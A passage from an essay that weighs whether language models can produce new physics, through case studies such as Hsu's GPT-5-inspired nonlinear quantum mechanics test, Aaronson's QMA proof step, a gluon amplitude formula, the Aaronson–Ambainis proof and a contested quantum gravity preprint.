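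Planck then had to explain why the formula worked. He borrowed a method from Ludwig Boltzmann, who in 1877 had divided energy into small equal parts to make it easier to count, then let the parts shrink to zero at the end. Planck kept them at a fixed size. Quantum theory therefore began with a recombination, and physicists needed years to see how much of the old framework they had to abandon. This history is a problem for a related objection in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), that language models only recombine what they have read, whereas a revolution such as special relativity requires abandoning the old framework.

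Zahavy's claim about bodily experience also has less force here, because nobody has felt an amplitude the way people feel themselves fall. When Heisenberg found his version of quantum mechanics in 1925, he gave up trying to picture the electron's orbit and worked with the frequencies and brightness of the light that atoms emit. Zahavy allows that mathematics may need a different kind of grounding from physics, and much of the work on quantum mechanics was closer to mathematics.

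He could reply, correctly, that Planck and Heisenberg had handled real objects all their lives and that interpreting the formula still took a leap. But he reports no experiment showing that a language model can't make such a leap. His evidence from machines includes the planetary-orbit study, but the small network in that study had read no physics. 张 reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of that study, has since called an AI system's disproof of an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture a real conceptual advance, though it drew on ideas already in print.

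If Zahavy is right about what is missing, developers may be able to add it. He suggests using simulated worlds in which a system can act and see what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) proposes letting a language model call such a simulation while it reasons, much as models already call a search engine.

### What success and failure would show

Roughly a thousand people held academic posts in physics in 1900, and only Max Planck found the formula for blackbody radiation. Lord Kelvin and Hendrik Lorentz did not, though they understood the physics of their time better than almost anyone. A model's failure to find quantum theory is therefore no reason to conclude that it didn't understand the physics it read.

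Suppose a model that reasons as well as a typical physicist of 1900 has one chance in 1,000 of finding the theory. It would fail 99.9% of the time, and a model that only imitates old writing would fail every time, so one failure hardly helps tell them apart. A success would be much more informative if no later text had leaked into the training data. But if a leak has even a 1% chance of supplying the answer, a success is ten times as likely to come from the leak as from the reasoning.

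Researchers can improve the odds by running the model many times. With 1,000 independent attempts, the better model has a 63% chance of finding the theory at least once. Somebody must then pick out the right answer, which is easy for a researcher who knows quantum mechanics but was very hard in 1900. The essay from 虎嗅网 argues that models can generate plenty of hypotheses but can't judge which strange one deserves years of work. Researchers can test this by having the model choose one answer and derive a number from it, such as how much the energy of the freed electrons rises with the frequency of the light. They can then check that number against Robert Millikan's careful measurements, published in 1916, which agreed with Einstein's formula.

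If a base model passed under these conditions, it would show that text prediction can produce ideas people have not already written down, but it would not settle the question of grounding.

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests another way to avoid leaks, which is to replace the date cutoff with artificial worlds that have hidden laws. If AI systems found simple theories there, or rediscovered old ones, but found no comparable new theories of the real world, the remaining laws of physics might be too complicated or too hard to test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses invented worlds to test current models, which avoids the shortage of old text. But those models have been trained on accounts of how physicists developed relativity and quantum mechanics, so the results can't show what a model trained only on nineteenth-century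 physics could have worked out.

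## New results in quantum theory obtained with language models

Somebody had already solved every problem in those tests, even the unpublished ones. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that physicists who wrote problems for Raju's test had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project. Some researchers now report that language models have helped them find results nobody had before. Such results have no answer key, so how people checked them matters a great deal.

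### A test for nonlinear quantum mechanics

In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, the physicist Stephen Hsu wrote that he thought his 2025 paper in *Physics Letters B* was the first research article in theoretical physics whose main idea came from an AI, in this case GPT-5. OpenAI executives promoted the paper as evidence that AI can contribute original ideas to physics.

The paper is about changing a basic rule of quantum mechanics. An operator called the Hamiltonian determines how a state changes with time, and it doesn't depend on the state itself, which is why physicists call the theory linear. In 1989 Steven Weinberg proposed a nonlinear version, in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski soon showed that this version would allow faster-than-light signals.

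Their argument works for a pair of entangled spins that always come out opposite. Suppose Bob's spin turns around the vertical axis at a rate proportional to its average vertical component. While the pair is entangled, that average is zero, so the spin doesn't turn. Alice, far away, then measures her particle along an axis tilted 60 degrees from the vertical. Bob's spin now points along her axis or opposite to it, and it turns in opposite directions in the two cases. After a quarter-turn, its horizontal part points in the same direction in both cases. If Bob measures along that direction, which is 30 degrees from his spin, the chance of "up" is cos²(15°), or about 93%. It would have been 50% if Alice had done nothing, so she can signal to him instantly by choosing whether to measure.

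In 2021 David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed a nonlinear theory that they said avoids such problems. Hsu wanted a test that would rule out theories of this kind. He had asked several models about a paper he wrote on the subject in 2014, and GPT-5 suggested using an old formulation of quantum field theory by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. In this formulation, physicists cut spacetime into slices, each of which represents all of space at one moment. Relativity doesn't favour any one way of slicing. If you push a slice slightly forward in time at a point x, and then at a distant point y, you should get the same state as if you had started with y. GPT-5's criterion requires exactly this:

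[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0.

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) is a small push at x, and the square brackets stand for the difference between applying two pushes in one order and in the reverse order. If the difference isn't zero, the theory conflicts with relativity.

Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, showed in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the criterion tests something else. A Hamiltonian is local if it is a sum of terms that each involve a single point in space. Oppenheim compared the three nonlinear theories from Hsu's paper with linear theories of the same form.

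| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local Hamiltonian | Passes | Passes |
| Nonlocal Hamiltonian | Fails | Fails |

Whether a theory passes the criterion depends on whether it is local, not whether it is linear. The nonlinear theory that passes is Weinberg's, which Gisin and Polchinski had already ruled out. Its problem appears when someone measures half of an entangled pair, and the criterion does not account for entanglement or measurement.

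Hsu's paper acknowledged that Weinberg's theory satisfied the equation at first, but argued that it would stop doing so at later times. Oppenheim calls that argument unwarranted. Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, finds it inconclusive but views the criterion more favorably. He points out that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails the criterion because of a term that is always zero in linear theories, so the criterion might still detect theories in which the nonlocality is hidden in how the Hamiltonian depends on the state. Oppenheim's description of the criterion as insensitive to nonlinearity is therefore slightly too strong, but he is right on the main point, because a test meant to exclude nonlinear theories isn't much use if the best-known one passes.

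Hsu replied that the new conditions might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought, since Kaplan and Rajendran's theory fails them. Kajuri objected that Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan had shown in the late 1990s that Tomonaga and Schwinger's method generally breaks down when physicists use it to go from one arbitrary slice to a distant one. Hsu answered that this doesn't affect his test, which concerns only small, local pushes.

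Critics of language models can say that GPT-5 produced competent equations but missed the central point of two highly cited papers. Oppenheim also asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, and none found the error until he prompted them towards it.

Defenders can answer that Hsu had published on this subject and missed the error too, as did the journal's peer reviewers. Oppenheim didn't see it at first either. In the original version of *We are in the era of Science Slop* (Oppenheim, 2025), he complained that the paper answered a question physicists had settled 35 years earlier, and he added the more serious criticism after a closer look. If missing this error shows that GPT-5 didn't understand quantum mechanics, it must show the same about several physicists. The case is good evidence that experts need to check a model's plausible arguments, but weak evidence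 about whether the model understood the theory.

### A missing step in a proof

*The QMA Singularity* (Aaronson, 2025) describes a smaller contribution that turned out to be correct. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, was working with Freek Witteveen on QMA, a class of yes-or-no problems in which a quantum computer checks a quantum state offered as proof that the answer is yes. If the answer is yes, the computer accepts at least one state with a probability of at least 2/3. If the answer is no, it accepts no state with a probability above 1/3.

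Computer scientists can modify Arthur's procedure to make these errors rarer. In June 2025 Witteveen and Stacey Jeffery found a way to reduce the chance that he rejects a valid proof to about 1/exp(exp(n)), where n is the size of the problem. Aaronson and Witteveen wanted to prove that no method can do better if it treats Arthur's procedure as a black box.

They got stuck on a matrix E(θ), a square table of numbers that vary with a parameter θ. They needed to show that its largest eigenvalue can't start near 0 and then stay extraordinarily close to 1 for a long time. Aaronson asked GPT-5, in the version that reasons before answering. Its first attempt was wrong, and he explained why. After a few more rounds, and within half an hour, it suggested looking at

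Tr[(I − E(θ))⁻¹] = Σ 1/(1 − λᵢ(θ)),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. An eigenvalue of 0.999999 contributes a million to this sum, so the sum is enormous whenever the largest eigenvalue is very close to 1. It is also a ratio of two polynomials whose degree the researchers could control, which let them limit how it behaves. They checked the step without AI. They had also chosen the question, written the rest of the proof and recognised the wrong attempts.

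Readers of the blog pointed out that the formula is a standard tool in the study of random matrices, and Sasho Nikolov noted that other mathematicians had used it for the same purpose, to control how close the largest eigenvalue gets to 1. Aaronson accepted that GPT-5 might have been trained on something like it, but said he would have called a student clever for suggesting it. Another reader, Phillip Harris, proposed a better function, det(I − E(θ)). This is the product of the factors 1 − λᵢ, so it is close to zero when any eigenvalue is close to 1. Aaronson expected it to simplify the proof and solve one of the paper's open problems.

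GPT-5 applied a known idea to a problem that nobody had used it for. This is easy to explain if it learned the idea from mathematical writing, but it also had to recognise that the idea fitted Aaronson's matrix, which takes more than repeating what it had read. One success doesn't show how often models manage this. Sam Hopkins, another researcher who commented, said most of his own exchanges of this kind produced arguments with hidden bugs.

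### A formula for gluons

The next case began with a claim in advanced textbooks about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A gluon's spin can point along its direction of motion or against it. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from an amplitude, as they do for a spin measurement. According to the textbooks, the simplest approximation to the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon in the collision has its spin pointing against its direction of motion.

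OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) announced that this is not always true. Four physicists, one of whom also worked for OpenAI, and an OpenAI executive had written a preprint showing that the standard argument fails when the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way. They calculated the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, but the expressions quickly became very long. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal version of GPT-5.2 then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. The researchers confirmed that the formula satisfies a standard rule for building larger amplitudes from smaller ones and behaves correctly when one gluon's energy becomes very small.

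Jakub Krys, who spent his doctorate on this kind of calculation, examined the preprint independently in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*. He credits people with finding the loophole, and adds that the required alignment can't occur in the spacetime physicists normally use to describe our universe, so a collider couldn't test the formula. He thinks simplifying the expressions took PhD-level skill, since it isn't obvious which manipulations to try or in what order. He puts his own chance of finding the final proof without substantial help below 5%. OpenAI didn't publish the conversations behind the proof, so he couldn't tell how much the researchers had guided the model.

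They did publish the conversation for a follow-up paper, which extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Krys was struck by how little the prompts steered GPT-5.2 Pro. Many were just "go ahead" or "yes please do that", but some gave real hints. One told it which theorem to use to simplify an expression, and another suggested a particular ordering of the variables. Krys says he understands only about 30% of the follow-up, so his judgement of the gluon paper deserves more weight than his judgement of this one.

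The announcement also quoted praise from Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. According to *OpenAI Conference at KITP*, a blog post by the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit, Craig and Andrew Strominger, a co-author of the preprint, have since become visiting scientists at OpenAI. Craig's position is a reason to discount his praise, but it doesn't affect the mathematical checks.

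The textbook claim is also a good test of the worry that a model will repeat any mistake careful authors share. Krys described the standard argument to Claude Opus 4.6, with web search off, and asked whether it had exceptions. In several attempts, the model never questioned the result in the way the physicists had. It found the flaw only when he said that the argument fails for certain momenta and asked which ones. So Claude Opus 4.6 repeated the textbooks by default, as the critics would predict, but could work out where they were wrong once it was told that the argument failed. Krys says that he hadn't doubted the claim either, though he had relied on it for years.

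### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof that specialists had been seeking since 2009. The proof concerns algorithms that answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of bits by looking some of them up. Mathematicians showed in 1998 that if a quantum algorithm makes T look-ups, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that if such a polynomial varies appreciably between inputs, at least one bit must have a substantial influence on it.

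If they were right, an ordinary computer could keep looking up the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial was nearly constant. This would give the quantum algorithm's answer for most inputs, without needing vastly more look-ups than the quantum algorithm does.

In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) says he believes the proof, although he hasn't yet worked through it. He believes it partly because human experts have studied it and PSI supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) explain the argument in detail in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. They say that neither PSI nor Anthropic paid them, though they used Anthropic's public models. The proof hadn't been peer reviewed when PSI announced it, but a machine check together with an explanation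 by outside experts is stronger verification than most new theorems get.

According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), PSI's David Turturean built the research system, gave it the problem and checked its results. The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof builds on earlier work by several mathematicians, but its key step is a new inequality. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, which cites TechCrunch, identifies the model as Claude Fable 5.2, which Turturean had early access to. Aaronson and Blanc's group describe it only as an unreleased Anthropic model. Aaronson doesn't know how much PSI's software contributed.

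This is the best evidence so far that a system built around a language model can produce an important result nobody had written. Researchers had organised research programmes around the conjecture without proving it. But the result is in mathematics. Quantum mechanics enters only through the 1998 theorem, and the rest concerns polynomials and strings of bits. The result therefore doesn't contradict Sutton, who thinks language models have no model of the physical world but makes an exception for working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions.

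The result also has less effect on quantum computing than some people claimed. Aaronson criticised the computer scientist Pedro Domingos for announcing that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem limits the quantum speed-up for yes-or-no questions about random bits, where Aaronson and Ambainis had never expected a large one. It doesn't affect Shor's algorithm for factoring numbers, which uses a repeating pattern in its input.

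### A disputed theory of quantum gravity

*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 25 November 2026) makes a much more ambitious claim, proposing a quantum version of general relativity for empty space. Physicists have tried to build such a theory for decades, but the usual approximations give infinite answers. Chandrasekaran describes a region of spacetime by data on the paths that light takes along its boundary, and applies the rules of quantum mechanics to those data. He reports that the theory gives a finite amplitude for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons, the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole, and Einstein's equations as an approximation.

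The sole author, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, lists his affiliation as Stanford University, but he also works for OpenAI, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. He used about 400 million tokens in what he called an intensive collaboration with GPT-6 Astra. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that the model helped with some of the calculations and proofs. It also describes his division of the work, in which the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter.

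Oppenheim (2026) replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* that the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He thinks its classical calculations are sound but has three main objections to the rest.

- The laws of general relativity don't depend on how you label the points of spacetime. Oppenheim says that Chandrasekaran assumes his quantum theory has this property and doesn't prove that any theory satisfies his assumptions.
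- The entropy result relies on a region of spacetime having a limited number of independent quantum states. Oppenheim says the proof of this assumes what it sets out to show.
- To recover Einstein's equations, Chandrasekaran uses a Hamiltonian that, according to Oppenheim, he never constructs.

The two contradict each other on the first point. In his introduction, Chandrasekaran promises a proof, in an appendix, that his version of gravity satisfies the axioms. Other specialists can settle this by checking the appendix, and the preprint shouldn't count as a success until they do.

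Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list 21 known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against each. They concluded that it solved one minor obstacle, avoided seven, assumed away six and didn't mention the other seven. Oppenheim says he hasn't verified every detail. Claude Opus 4.5 had missed the error in Hsu's paper a year earlier, so the tally is a useful list of things to check but weak as an independent judgement.

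Woit was harsher, calling the preprint worthless and a publicity stunt. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer objected that it contained no testable hypotheses and overlapped with published ideas. Kajuri was more sympathetic. He thought the amount of work in the preprint would once have taken years, and that it would have attracted less attention and less hostility without the AI connection.

Days before the preprint appeared, Farmer argued in Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) that a physical theory can be mathematically perfect and still describe some other universe, and that only observation can show that it describes ours. By that standard, neither language models nor the people working on string theory or loop quantum gravity have solved quantum gravity.

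Formal proof doesn't remove the problem, as another dispute from the same autumn shows. OpenAI had announced a mathematical construction it described as a unified completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. Outside experts mainly checked whether the Lean version of a related but simpler result matched OpenAI's description in words. In another post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit objects that the larger construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles mass. Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a physicist still has to decide whether the theorem is about the particles we observe.

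### Reasoning and learning from text

A correct new proof can't be a copy of an old one, so the gluon and Aaronson–Ambainis results are strong evidence that these systems can reason through long and unfamiliar arguments. The results are much weaker evidence about what a model learns from predicting text, because all the systems had also been through post-training. Researchers disagree about how much reinforcement learning adds to what a base model can already do, and Krys wondered whether the internal model that proved the gluon formula had been through an especially large amount of reinforcement learning.

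Post-training can also include teaching by experts. Farmer says she has been paid to teach leading AI companies' models to reason through mathematics and physics problems. A model trained on her lessons still learns from text, but unlike most writing on the web, that text is written to show the model correct reasoning.

The models probably learned most of the facts they needed for these results from text, during training or through a web search. GPT-5 had to know about a little-used formulation of quantum field theory to help Hsu, and a standard trick with eigenvalues to help Aaronson. Krys says that the gluon proof combines knowledge from many obscure parts of the subject. Rewards for right answers are an unlikely source of such facts. Post-training may have contributed more to the persistence and accuracy needed to turn them into a proof.

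People also chose the problem in every successful case, so none of these cases tests Zahavy's claim that language models can't make the leap from experience to new axioms.

The gluon formula would be a good test of what text prediction can do. Researchers could take a base model whose training text ends before February 2026, give it the simplified expressions for three, four, five and six gluons, and have it generate 1,000 continuations. A program would check each general formula in the continuations against the known rule for seven or more gluons. A lucky guess would almost never pass. If even a few continuations contained the right formula, predicting text would have been enough to produce the conjecture, though not necessarily the proof.
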